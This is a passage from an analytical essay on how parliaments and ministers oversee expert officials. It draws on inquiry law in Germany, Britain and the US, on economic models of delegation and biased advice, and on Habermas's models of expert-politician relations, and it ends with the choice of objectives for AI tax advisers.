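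Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 16 December 2020*, the government may refuse to let an official who handles a confidential informant testify to an inquiry if imperative reasons of state security require it in the individual case. The court also called parliamentary oversight of intelligence paramount because the services work covertly. In another decision, it reasoned that parliament cannot do its work without sharing in the government's secret knowledge, but that the government remains responsible for official secrets. The result is much closer to Weber's remedy than anything the Reichstag achieved, though members have least access where outsiders are least able to check the officials by other means.

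### Westminster's committees and the Osmotherly rules

The House of Commons now does much of its detailed scrutiny through select committees, cross-party groups that mostly cover one department each. These committees can send for people and papers. But officials who give evidence follow Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly rules. Under the rules, officials speak for their ministers and under their direction, and they do not reveal the advice they gave. Parliament has never formally accepted these limits.

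A committee can therefore ask the flood engineer how high the river might rise, but she will not say whether she advised the minister to build a higher wall. The government argues that officials would advise less frankly if they had to repeat their advice in public, and that an official who had openly contradicted one minister could hardly serve the next. Weber's account of official honour supports this, yet he also wanted parliamentary committees to question officials under oath. He did not explain how an official could serve loyally after losing an argument and also tell a committee about it. A committee can avoid some of the difficulty by asking the engineer for the estimates and an outsider for an opinion on them.

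The Commons has few usable penalties. In 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings, a former special adviser, for refusing to appear before a committee investigating disinformation, and a few months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

The whole House can also demand papers through a humble address, a formal request to the monarch that the government treats as binding. It did so in February 2026 for documents about Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. Under pressure from Labour's own MPs, ministers agreed that papers they thought too sensitive to publish would go to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses. This was close to the arrangement Weber proposed for secrets, but the opposition could not have forced it alone. The Commons does not give a minority of any fixed size the right to start an inquiry.

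### Subpoenas in Washington

Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents. In response, a president may invoke executive privilege, the claim that he can keep certain communications confidential, including advice from his aides. The constitution doesn't mention it, but the Supreme Court recognised a limited form in 1974 when it ordered Richard Nixon to give up his tapes for a criminal trial.

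If an official defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold him in contempt, but the Justice Department, which is part of the executive, decides whether to prosecute. The committee that issued the subpoena can also sue, but that is slow. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Donald Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not answer its questions until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

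The majority normally controls subpoenas, so Congress can investigate a president much more easily when the other party holds the chamber or his own party splits. In July 2025, three Republicans on a House subcommittee joined the Democrats in voting to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The subpoena left the department to choose what to send first. The committee published some 33,000 pages in September, and Democrats complained that most were already public. Much more came out only after Congress passed a law in November, with support from nearly every member of both parties, ordering the department to release the files.

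### Late, partisan and dependent on good questions

Inquiries often come late, and McGahn's testimony is an extreme example. *Political Control and Parliamentary Committees of Inquiry* (Keppel, 2022) regards such committees as the most comprehensive instruments of political control in Germany and Austria, but they come into use once a suspicious case has reached the public. By then the policy has been carried out and may already have failed. Weber would have answered that the threat of an inquiry influences officials earlier, and that standing committees need not wait for a scandal. The threat weakens, however, if officials expect to have retired before anyone asks. A late inquiry can still show how a department's forecasts turned out, which gives the next minister something to check its advice against.

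Party conflict is harder to remove, because the minority right depends on it. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Effective Legislative Investigations* describes Austrian inquiries as an opportunity for a showdown between government and opposition. Opposition members read dull files because they hope to find something damaging, and few others have as good a reason. The same motive makes them look for someone to blame, so they will want to know whether an official hid the cracked embankment but may lose interest in an honest estimate that proved wrong. Inquiries are therefore likely to be better at extracting official information than at testing technical knowledge. When members of opposing parties agree, as they did in 1925 on criminal guilt, their finding deserves more trust than one that follows party lines.

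A committee must also know what to ask for. If nobody tells the members that an inspector visited the embankment in March, they won't demand his report. Weber wanted professional members of parliament, with their own offices and staff for this work. Without such help, a committee may be unable to use even complete disclosure. A department ordered to hand over everything can send 40,000 pages, which would take one member about forty working weeks to read at two and a half minutes a page.

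## When a less informed decision-maker gives way: models and experiments

Weber thought that officials usually get their way in routine business, but he did not say how often, or what would change it. Economists have since used models to answer both questions, though these reduce the minister and his official to a few numbers. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) start from Weber's account of officials who control an administration they do not own. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". Most of their examples are companies, but they also mention that a president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

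### How often the official gets her way

In the model, a minister must choose one of several projects that look alike until someone studies them. E is the probability that the minister learns what each project would bring, and e is the probability that his official does. If the minister learns, he picks the project he likes best, whatever the official thinks. If only the official learns, she proposes her own favourite and he approves it. He could refuse, but a blind choice might be disastrous, and if their interests are close enough, her proposal is better for him than no project. Her proposal is therefore adopted with probability (1 − E)e.

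Suppose the minister understands 20% of files and the official 90%, so that E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The official's view prevails when only she understands the file, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. The minister decides on his own knowledge in 20%, and in the other 8% neither of them knows enough and nothing happens. If he raises E to 0.5, her share falls to 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, although his formal authority hasn't changed.

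Overload and urgency lower E, so the minister with one day to approve the flood wall will probably sign. E also falls when several superiors, or in an extreme case a parliament of 650 members, share the benefit of checking, because each has less reason to do the work.

The second calculation assumed that the official works as hard as before. In the full model, learning about the projects takes effort, and she puts in less when she expects the minister to choose for himself. Suppose her e falls in proportion to the chance that he is uninformed. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.5 then cuts e from 0.9 to about 0.56. Her view prevails in only 28% of cases, but in 22% nobody knows what to do.

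Whether the minister gains from his extra reading depends on how closely he and the official agree. If her favourite project is worth 80% as much to him as his own favourite, the reading lowers his average result from 78% to 73% of the best he could get, not counting the time it takes. If her favourite is worth only 50% as much to him, the reading raises his average result from 56% to 64%.

This effect arises when people are searching for good projects. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with misconduct such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance which action is wrong and closer checking improves behavior. A minister therefore risks little by asking whether anyone hid the report on the cracked embankment.

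Aghion and Tirole also work out when an official will help her minister to learn. Let β be the share of her best result that she gets when he picks his own favourite project, and let e be the probability that she is informed. If the minister becomes informed, she gets β, and if he stays ignorant, she gets her full result with probability e. She gains by helping him only if β is larger than e. An official who is informed nine times in ten would gain only if his choice gave her more than 90% of her best result. Weber said that officials prefer a poorly informed parliament. In this model, ordinary disagreement about projects is enough to produce that preference, even if officials don't mind criticism, and the preference is strongest among the officials who know most.

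### Why a biased expert's advice turns vague

Officials often advise on more than which project to choose. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who cannot prove what she says and wants something slightly different from the person she advises. In the model, she can credibly report only the range in which the truth lies, and her advice becomes less precise as their interests diverge.

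The simplest version of the model fits the flood wall. The right height could be anywhere from 2 to 6 metres, all equally likely, and only the engineer knows which it is. The model rescales this range so that the lowest possible height is 0 and the highest is 1. The minister wants the right height, and his loss is the square of his error. The engineer wants the right height plus a margin b, perhaps because people will blame her for a flood but not for the cost. The minister knows she wants this margin.

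If he believed any exact figure she gave him, she would add b to it. He knows that, so he would subtract b, and she would then have reason to add more, until exact figures gave him no information. Broad categories can still be informative, because to exaggerate she would have to say "medium" instead of "low", which may lead him to build the wall higher than even she wants.

The messages are credible only if an engineer whose true figure lies on the border between two ranges is indifferent between them. Each range must therefore be 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges fill the scale when Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since w must be above zero, N different messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

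With b at 0.05, or 20 centimetres of wall, the expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so she can use at most three. The cut points are about 0.13 and 0.47, so "low" means 2 to 2.5 metres, "medium" means 2.5 to 3.9, and "high" means 3.9 to 6. The minister builds to the middle of whichever range she names. With b at 0.25, the expression is exactly 1 for two messages, so even "low" and "high" are no longer credible, and he builds 4 metres whatever she says.

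The minister loses a lot of information here even though the engineer never deceives him and he reads each message correctly. The model assumes that he knows her bias, which a new minister may not. If he thinks she has none, he will believe the exact figure she gives and build the wall she wants.

### Asking or letting the official decide

The minister could also hand the decision to the engineer. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared the two arrangements and found that delegating is better unless the conflict of interest is large relative to what the decision-maker doesn't know. The wall example shows why, and the table gives the minister's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for four sizes of bias.

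| Extra height the engineer wants | Messages she can convey | Error if he asks her | Error if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 3 | 0.50 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.4 m | 2 | 0.70 m | 0.4 m |
| 1.0 m | 1 (no information) | 1.15 m | 1.0 m |
| 1.2 m | 1 (no information) | 1.15 m | 1.2 m |

A minister who insists on deciding for himself can therefore end up with a wall that is worse by his own standards. Dessein adds that keeping a veto is usually also worse for him than delegating fully, unless the conflict between his aims and the official's is extreme.

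Ministers should be slow to act on this result. They often face a plan that they can only approve or reject. In *Accept or Reject*, a later model of such decisions, an uninformed decision-maker gets the same outcome by asking the expert for advice as by delegating the decision to her. Keeping formal authority then makes no difference to the decision, though the minister still has to answer for it. An expert who expects to decide alone may also learn only what serves her own choice. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* describes problems in which having to give advice leads the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both sides.

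A minister can also delegate within limits, for example by letting the engineer choose any height up to 5 metres. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested this in a laboratory. A manager had three projects to choose from, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid the manager 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's best project paid the reverse, and a compromise paid each of them 80. The experimenters varied how likely the fourth situation was. The manager could ask the worker and then choose, or could let the worker choose from all or some of the projects.

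Managers who delegated allowed fewer projects when conflict was more likely, as theory predicts. But the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on whether they delegated, and many kept the decision and asked the workers for information. Asking worked better than the simplest predictions suggested, because workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it mainly when those interests clashed. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think that a modest number of trusting managers may have helped by giving workers a reason to keep their messages meaningful. An adviser's honesty when she and a minister want the same thing is therefore poor evidence that she will be honest when they don't. A minister who checks her record should look for past cases in which she had a reason to mislead him.

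### What a second adviser adds

Early modern princes set their experts against each other. Economists have worked out when this helps, which depends on whether the advisers can prove what they say. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) divides most of the theory into models where advisers can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, and models, including Crawford and Sobel's, where they can say anything.

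In a 1986 article on relying on interested parties, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied advisers who can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. A sceptical minister may need only one such adviser. If he knows that she has gauge readings and she does not show them to him, he can assume that they damage her case. She therefore does better to show him any readings except the worst possible ones. But he has to know that the readings exist and which decision she favours.

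Competition between advisers can make up for a minister's lack of suspicion if, whenever he is about to make the wrong choice, someone prefers the right one and can prove that it is right. In the flood case, a Treasury official who wants a cheaper wall will point out readings that the engineer left out, if he has seen them. If only the engineer's department holds the files, the official can only say that the wall is expensive. A right of inquiry can give a rival adviser access to those files.

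Vijay Krishna and John Morgan took up the second kind in 2001. In their model, two experts who know the truth speak in turn to a decision-maker who knows how each is biased. Hearing both is no better than hearing only the less biased one if they lean the same way, but a second expert always helps if they lean opposite ways. A single round still does not bring out the whole truth, but a further round in which the experts can rebut each other may. Some AI researchers have adopted a similar idea by having two systems debate before a human judge.

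Two engineers from the same department who both want a high wall therefore give the minister little counter-expertise. An engineer and an accountant with opposite aims would help more if the accountant also knew the truth about the river. Opposed interests are easy to find in government, but the model also requires the opponents to be equally expert. Neither model covers two honest engineers who fitted the same wrong curve, since they have nothing to reveal.

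Rival officials can help a minister even when one reports through the other. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who receives a junior official's advice through a senior one. If the two officials have opposite biases, the filtered advice can serve the minister better than delegation does, for some degrees of disagreement. Under these assumptions, a superior's omissions from a report, which worried Weber, can make the rest of it more believable.

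### Bureaus that want bigger budgets

These models do not specify what officials want. In his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, the American economist William Niskanen assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, because it brings salary, reputation and influence. Because the bureau knows its costs and its political sponsor does not, the bureau can make the sponsor a take-it-or-leave-it offer of one quantity of service for one price.

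Suppose Q kilometres of embankment are worth 10Q − Q²/2 million pounds to the minister, and each kilometre costs £6 million. The first kilometre protects the town and later ones protect mostly fields, so each adds less than the one before. If he knew the cost, he would build 4 kilometres, worth £32 million, for £24 million. The bureau instead offers 8 kilometres for £48 million, which is exactly what they are worth to him, so he neither gains nor loses by accepting. The bureau is twice the size he would have chosen, but he would find no waste by comparing its spending with the work done.

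Critics attacked both of Niskanen's main assumptions. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that managers prefer money left over after costs, which they can spend as they like, to a bigger budget. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy held that senior officials would rather do interesting policy work in small units close to ministers, and would happily pass large routine budgets to someone else. In 1983 Gary Miller and Terry Moe pointed out that a legislature need not accept an all-or-nothing offer. It can hide how much it values the service and ask the bureau what it would supply at several prices. If the minister in the example above learned the cost of each kilometre this way, he could order 4 kilometres.

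The third criticism weakens Niskanen's conclusion most, because the bureau's advantage depends on its control of the offer as well as on what it knows. Weber's officials have the same advantage when they write the options a minister chooses from. A minister who can demand different options regains some authority, even without acquiring the officials' expertise.

### Regular inspection or waiting for complaints

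A politician can leave some of the checking to others. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways Congress can watch the executive. In "police patrol" oversight, members look for problems themselves by reading reports, holding hearings and examining a sample of what an agency does. In "fire alarm" oversight, members set up rules that let citizens and interest groups see an agency's decisions, object to them and seek a remedy. Members then step in when somebody complains.

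McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress would rather respond to complaints than patrol for problems, and that they are right to. Legislators who patrol spend most of their time on decisions that bother nobody, and they may still miss the ones that do. Complaints take little of legislators' time, and a member who deals with one earns a voter's gratitude. On this view, scholars who saw few hearings and concluded that Congress had neglected oversight had looked only for patrols.

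Relying on complaints works only for harm that somebody outside the agency notices in time. Residents will complain about a flooded street but not about a 1% estimate that should have been 2%, because they can't see the error. Organised groups also complain more easily than others do. And a complaint, like the farmers' calls for dredging on the Somerset Levels, shows that someone is unhappy but not that the officials were wrong. Routine inspection by people with technical knowledge protects better against hidden errors, though relying on complaints costs less when errors are visible.

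Political pressure can also be a reason to let officials prevail. *The Unelected Hand* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) models a politician who knows the right policy but avoids it because voters would think a special interest had bought him. If officials can often override him, he gains less by pandering and may stop. In the model, a moderate amount of official influence can be best for voters, since too much would leave officials captured by special interests unchecked. This weakens the assumption that a politician who gains real authority will use it well. It does not address Weber's claim about dilettantes, because the politician in the model knows as much as his officials.

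### Do officials steer politicians?

In 1962, President Kennedy at first wanted a small, precise air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Air Force told him that only a massive attack would work, and he chose a naval blockade instead. Civilian experts later found that the precise strike had been feasible. Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2021), in *How bureaucrats shape political decisions*, retell this story from Graham Allison's study of the crisis. The blockade succeeded, so the wrong advice may have led to a better outcome, but it determined the choice of a president who could not check it in time.

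Such cases are hard to generalise from, because when a politician agrees with his officials, they may have persuaded him or they may have guessed what he wanted to hear. Bach (2021), in *Bureaucracies and Policy Ideas*, stresses that officials consider what politicians will accept when they develop proposals. Blom-Hansen and colleagues ran survey experiments with politicians and officials in five political systems to test who influences whom. An earlier outline of the project, *The Political Power of Bureaucrats*, names Denmark, Belgium, Italy and the United States, and starts from Weber's description of the politician as a dilettante facing experts.

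The researchers investigated three linked questions. The first was whether officials are willing to use information to influence policy. Few would admit this openly, so some officials saw a list of harmless statements, and others saw the same list with one sensitive statement added. Each official reported only how many statements he agreed with, so nobody could tell which officials accepted the sensitive one. To use invented figures, if the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the difference would mean that about 40% of officials accepted the sensitive statement.

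Next, politicians used an online board to pick information from several sources before making a decision, so the researchers could see how much the politicians relied on officials. The last test varied how the information was presented. The results supported all three links. Officials were generally willing to influence decisions through information, politicians relied on what officials supplied, and the presentation changed which policies politicians preferred.

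This is direct evidence for the influence that Weber described, but weaker evidence of its misuse. An official who presents a sound plan persuasively also wants to influence policy, and most people would call that her job. The experiments tested the links separately, and none showed an official's misleading report leading to a decision that the politician would have rejected had he known the facts.

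Politicians also start with views of their own. *Role of Evidence in Politics* reports survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians, whose existing attitudes biased how they read factual information. Giving them more evidence made the bias stronger, although the researchers had expected the opposite. In related work, Christensen and Moynihan studied Danish city councillors, whose councils handle about half of the country's public spending. They gave the councillors a table of user satisfaction and asked which provider of care for the elderly had done best, a question with one correct answer. They concluded that motivated reasoning distorts how politicians judge policy information. Officials would find it hard to steer councillors like these against their convictions, and easier to steer them by telling them what they already believed.

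### Brazilian mayors and research findings

Brazilian mayors have wide powers over local policy, so they are a good group for testing how information affects actual decisions. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with a national confederation of municipalities. In the first, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn what a randomly chosen study had found. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36.

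Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved further for larger studies. They did not treat studies from poorer countries as more relevant to Brazil. About a quarter did not change their estimates. On average the officials did not favour findings that confirmed their views, unlike the Danish politicians, although the test was imprecise. The subject may explain some of the difference, since few people have a political identity tied to the size of a gain in test scores.

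The second experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors who were coming to a convention in Brasília and invited them to a 45-minute session. A presenter explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes increase compliance, and described the trials behind this claim. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Fifteen to 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their town sent such letters.

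In the control group, 32% of towns did. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. Not everyone who was invited came, so the invitation itself raised it by only about 4 points. The effect is still large for a 45-minute session, and it lasted more than a year. The politicians also informed their towns' tax officials, whose beliefs about the letters changed too.

The letters were cheap and simple, and the session may have worked partly because mayors learned that such letters exist, or because it drew their attention to unpaid taxes. Hjort and colleagues found no increase in the use of another tax policy, financial rewards for paying, which is some evidence against the second explanation. They also acknowledge that a plain recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well.

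That last possibility matters most for Weber's claim. Everything the presenter said came from real trials, and the mayors trusted the confederation that had invited them. No comparison group received a slanted summary, so we cannot learn from the experiment whether the mayors would have noticed one. The mayors who preferred larger studies were using a sensible test of quality, but they got the number of participants from the same people who gave them the result.

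## Three models of how experts and politicians should relate

A minister may change his aims once he learns what he would have to give up to achieve them or what else they would bring about, though economists who model advice usually take those aims as given. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) addressed this problem in his essay "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion" (dated to 1963 in Sager 2007, *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*). He described three ways to divide the work between experts and politicians, which he called decisionist, technocratic and pragmatist.

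### Ends and means

In the decisionist model, politicians choose the ends and experts supply the means. The minister decides how safe the river town should be, and the engineers work out how high to build the wall. Decisionists think that ends depend on values, and that expertise can't show one value to be better than another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, a decisionist government gets its legitimacy from voters who periodically approve or reject what their leaders have done. The leaders don't have to discuss the ends with voters beforehand.

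In the technocratic model, politicians have little left to choose. Helmut Schelsky, a German sociologist, argued in 1961 that technical progress would leave one best answer to each problem. In his "technical state", politicians would appear to decide but would only carry out the solutions experts had found. The French writer Jacques Ellul had reached a similar conclusion in *La Technique* (1954), though he thought it a catastrophe. Technocrats often appeal to "objective necessities" such as economic growth or national security. Habermas objected that such appeals remove the real questions from debate, since people can want different kinds of growth for different reasons.

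Habermas preferred the pragmatist model, which he drew from the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952). In this model, experts, politicians and the public revise ends and means together, because people often find out what an aim is worth only when they see what it takes to reach it. Dewey's method of inquiry starts from a problem. Those involved work out what would count as solving it, propose means, consider the likely consequences, and revisit their aims in light of those consequences. After acting, they check what happened and reconsider again.

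Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, give an example from climate policy. A government sets out to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest way uses a lot of bioenergy, which is fuel made from plants. Growing the plants takes land from food crops and may push up food prices. Clearing new land for them also releases greenhouse gases. The government might then look for other means, add food security to its goals, or even reconsider the 2°C target. A decisionist expert, told to find the cheapest way to 2°C, would have no reason to suggest either change to the goals.

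### How far Weber was a decisionist

Habermas took Weber as his main example of a decisionist, and the label partly fits. In his 1904 essay on objectivity, Weber wrote that science can't tell anyone "what he should do – but rather what he can do" (quoted in Eyal 2019, *Trans-science as a vocation*). He thought choosing an end took will and conscience, which no scientist could supply for someone else.

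But the same essay gives experts a good deal to say about ends. They can show a politician that an end can't be achieved, what he would have to sacrifice for it, and what else would follow from pursuing it. They can also show him that his ends conflict, or that they rest on a principle he hadn't noticed. A politician who hears this may well drop his original goal, as he might in the pragmatist model.

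Weber thought that someone could understand every consequence and still have to choose between ultimate values without help from reason. He expected the politician to make that choice and answer for it, whereas Dewey would have had the politician keep discussing it with the people affected. Weber was not a technocrat, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Ausbruch aus dem stahlharten Gehäuse der Hörigkeit*, credit him with identifying the danger of experts whose proposals seem to have no alternative.

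### A limit for an air pollutant

Suppose a minister has to set a legal limit for a pollutant in a city's air. People there now breathe 20 micrograms of it per cubic metre, and it kills about 200 of them a year. Studies at this level and above show that deaths rise in proportion to the dose, but nobody has good data for lower levels. The dose-response curve, which relates exposure to harm, might continue as a straight line down to zero. In that case 10 micrograms would kill 100 people a year and 5 micrograms would kill 50. Or the body might cope with small doses, so that the curve reaches zero at 10 micrograms and a limit below that would save no more lives.

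Everyone in this invented case agrees to go down to 10. Going further, to 5, would cost another £200 million a year, and the minister has to decide whether to add this safety margin.

He can't expect more research to settle the matter soon. In 1972 Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote about "trans-science", meaning questions of fact that scientists can state but cannot in practice answer. One of his examples was whether low-level radiation causes cancer. Eyal reports that Weinberg thought finding out with 95% confidence would take eight billion mice.

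Under the decisionist model, the minister might tell his experts that the government will pay up to £5 million to prevent a death. If they assume the straight line, the stricter limit prevents 50 deaths at £4 million each, so they recommend 5 micrograms. If they assume small doses are harmless, they recommend 10. The minister set the end, but the experts chose the safety margin when they picked a curve, and he may not know they had a choice.

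Technocrats would leave all of this to the experts, including how much to spend on preventing a death. The minister would sign a regulation containing a number that the public would probably take for a scientific finding.

Under the pragmatist model, the experts would publish both curves, with the deaths and costs that each implies at several limits. Residents, doctors and firms would then respond. They might point out that most of the exposure comes from lorries on one road, so moving the lorries could do more good than a stricter limit for the whole city. The minister would still have the right to decide, but he would choose the margin after this discussion, when he understood what the choice involved, and he would revisit it when new data came in.

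### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot leave value judgements to others. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought we should be more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

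In the pollutant case, let p be the probability that the straight line is right, and v the amount, in millions of pounds, that the government will pay to prevent a death. The stricter limit prevents 50p deaths on average, so it is worth £200 million when 50pv is more than 200, or when p is more than 4/v. The government should therefore adopt it once p passes 80% if v is 5, or 40% if v is 10. Experts who report a danger below 10 micrograms only when they are 95% sure of it are acting as if v were about 4.2, though probably nobody has told them to use that figure.

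In 1956 Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and leave the decision to the politician. This works well in the pollutant case, because a minister who hears "60%" can apply his own value of v. Isaac Levi developed another reply, that scientists can follow a fixed standard of evidence without considering what is at stake in each case. A minister who knows the standard can only partly allow for it. If experts who require 95% tell him that they have not established any danger, he cannot tell whether they think danger is 10% likely or 90%.

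Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, pointing out that a scientist who reports 60% has still decided that the evidence is good enough to support that figure. From 2000 onwards, Heather Douglas strengthened the objection by showing how early in their research scientists make such decisions. One of her cases was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue years apart counted different numbers of tumours. Counting a doubtful growth as a tumour makes an unnecessarily strict limit on dioxin more likely, while leaving it out makes a dangerously lax one more likely.

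She could count the slides twice, once strictly and once loosely, and report both totals. Experts can do this for a few large choices, such as which curve to use, and a minister can reasonably insist on it. They can't do it for the hundreds of small choices behind a 200-page plan, and the minister could not read the result if they did. So Rudner and Douglas are right that experts cannot avoid value judgements altogether. But experts should still try to separate facts from values, because the minister gains from every important judgement they hand back to him.

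Edenhofer and Kowarsch make the stronger claim that facts and values are always entangled, partly because scientists have to value things like consistency. But an engineer can value consistency without taking a side on how high a wall should be. Their better point is that words such as "risk" and "efficiency" describe and evaluate at the same time. For example, an expert who calls the 10-microgram limit efficient has already decided which costs to count.

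### Advocates, brokers and silence

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished an issue advocate, who argues for one choice, from an honest broker, who sets out a range of options for the decision-maker to choose from. An advocate would tell the minister to set the limit at 5 micrograms. A broker would give him the limits of 5 and 10 and the plan for the lorries, along with the expected deaths under each curve.

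Pielke worried about "stealth issue advocates", who claim only to report the science while steering the decision, but he did not object to open advocates. Edenhofer and Kowarsch add that researchers can become stealth advocates without meaning to. Some policymakers also want such advocacy, because they can use scientific authority to justify decisions they have already made.

A broker still has to decide which options to include. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They want politicians and others with a stake to help choose the options. Pielke thought a group of experts with different views would usually make a better broker than one person. Such a group would also supply some counter-expertise. The minister would still be choosing from other people's list, but he'd have more reason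 to think they had debated what to include.

Brokers may also be too cautious. Weinberg wanted scientists to say where science ends, but Eyal thinks this is no longer enough, because tobacco companies and others have used scientists' admissions of uncertainty to delay regulation for years. Eyal wants experts to keep giving their judgement when they are unsure, while admitting the doubt. A broker can do this if she labels her judgement. Telling the minister "I think the straight line is right, but I wouldn't put it above 70%" is more useful than saying nothing.

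### What can the public judge?

The pragmatist model depends on the public having something useful to say. The American journalist Walter Lippmann doubted this in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925). He argued that people know most public affairs only through simplified pictures in their heads, and lack the time and means to correct them. Lippmann wanted independent experts to supply officials with facts. The public would step in only when a dispute became a crisis, and would back whichever side seemed readier to follow fair rules. Lippmann's citizen is worse off than Weber's political dilettante, because the dilettante can question officials.

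Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), but drew a different conclusion. He compared the public to someone wearing a shoe, who knows that it pinches and where, even though the shoemaker knows better how to mend it. Experts who lost touch with such complaints would become a class with interests of its own and no longer know which problems to solve. Citizens could leave the research to experts, but they needed to be able to judge how the findings affected their common concerns. Dewey thought that better education and public debate could teach them to do this.

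In the pollutant case, each of them is right about part of the problem. Residents know which road the lorries use and what closing a local factory would do to them. But even if 50 of them die each year from low doses, nobody can tell which 50, and no resident can tell from experience which curve is correct. Public discussion can therefore improve the list of options and how their drawbacks are weighed, but it can do little to test the technical knowledge behind the curves.

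### Time, money and who turns up

Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that their version of the pragmatist model would be arduous, and large environmental assessments can take hundreds of researchers several years. A minister with one day to approve a flood wall cannot use this model. The effort is easier to justify for a rule that will last decades, such as a pollution limit, than for most of a minister's decisions.

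Dewey's method includes checking the results after acting, so speed is less of a problem than it looks. The minister can set the limit at 10 micrograms this year and schedule a review for five years later. But the review may never happen, or firms that have built plants to suit that limit may fight any change.

Getting the right people to take part is harder. A firm that stands to lose millions will send lawyers and toxicologists to every meeting. The people whom the pollutant would kill don't know who they are, so they have no special reason to come. Experts and officials may also prefer to settle things among themselves. In Eyal's account, the Dutch health ministry formally puts a question to the national Health Council and receives an answer, but their staffs meet beforehand to agree on the problem and the wording, partly to keep controversies out of public view. The staffs revise questions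 and answers together, as a pragmatist would want, but they don't include the public.

Sager tested Habermas's models on alcohol prevention in the Swiss cantons, which largely run their own policies. He concluded from a written survey that cantons where administrators dominated had broader and more adequate policies, while cantons where either scientists or politicians had a lot of influence delivered more. The best combination overall was dominant administrators with close ties to scientists, which is closer to technocracy than to Dewey's pragmatism. The evidence is modest, because Switzerland has only 26 cantons and a survey cannot show that the arrangement caused the results. A pragmatist could also object that residents may never have wanted a broad policy.

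### Giving an AI adviser its goal

Under the decisionist model, a minister would give an AI adviser a goal and ask it for means. The system would have to show him where its answer depended on a value judgement, such as the choice of a curve for the pollutant, and leave that judgement to him. Under the technocratic model, he would let the system recommend the goal too, so its accuracy and the choices of the people who built it would matter more than anything he knew. Under the pragmatist model, the system would offer several options and describe effects the minister hadn't asked about, in a form the public could discuss.

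Tax policy is a hard case because a system that optimises taxes must start with an objective function, a formula that scores each outcome. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a country that agrees to reduce economic inequality and lets an AI system find the taxes that would do it. The system would use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to vary the taxes, measure how people responded, and adjust them. Policymakers would first have to choose the objective function, which taxes and exemptions the system could change, and which data it could use.

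This is a thought experiment, and it goes beyond an AI adviser because the system would put the taxes into effect itself. Real research is closer to advice. *The AI Economist*, which Mökander and Schroeder discuss, describes a system that designed taxes for a simulated economy whose taxpayers also learned and adapted. By the researchers' measure, the system achieved higher social welfare than standard alternatives. A finance minister who adopted such a tax schedule because of that result would also be adopting the researchers' measure of welfare.

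The choice of measure can change which policy an AI system recommends. Imagine a country of two households with incomes of £20,000 and £80,000. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality that is zero when incomes are equal, is 0.30. One tax plan would leave the households with £18,000 and £42,000, and another with £30,000 and £78,000. The Gini index falls to 0.20 under the first plan and to about 0.22 under the second, so a system designed only to minimise it would choose the plan that makes both households poorer. Mökander and Schroeder suggest adding a constraint, such as the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible, which would lead the system to choose the second plan. A minister could easily mistake the choice of index for a technical detail and leave it to an analyst, just as he might leave the choice of curve to the pollution experts.

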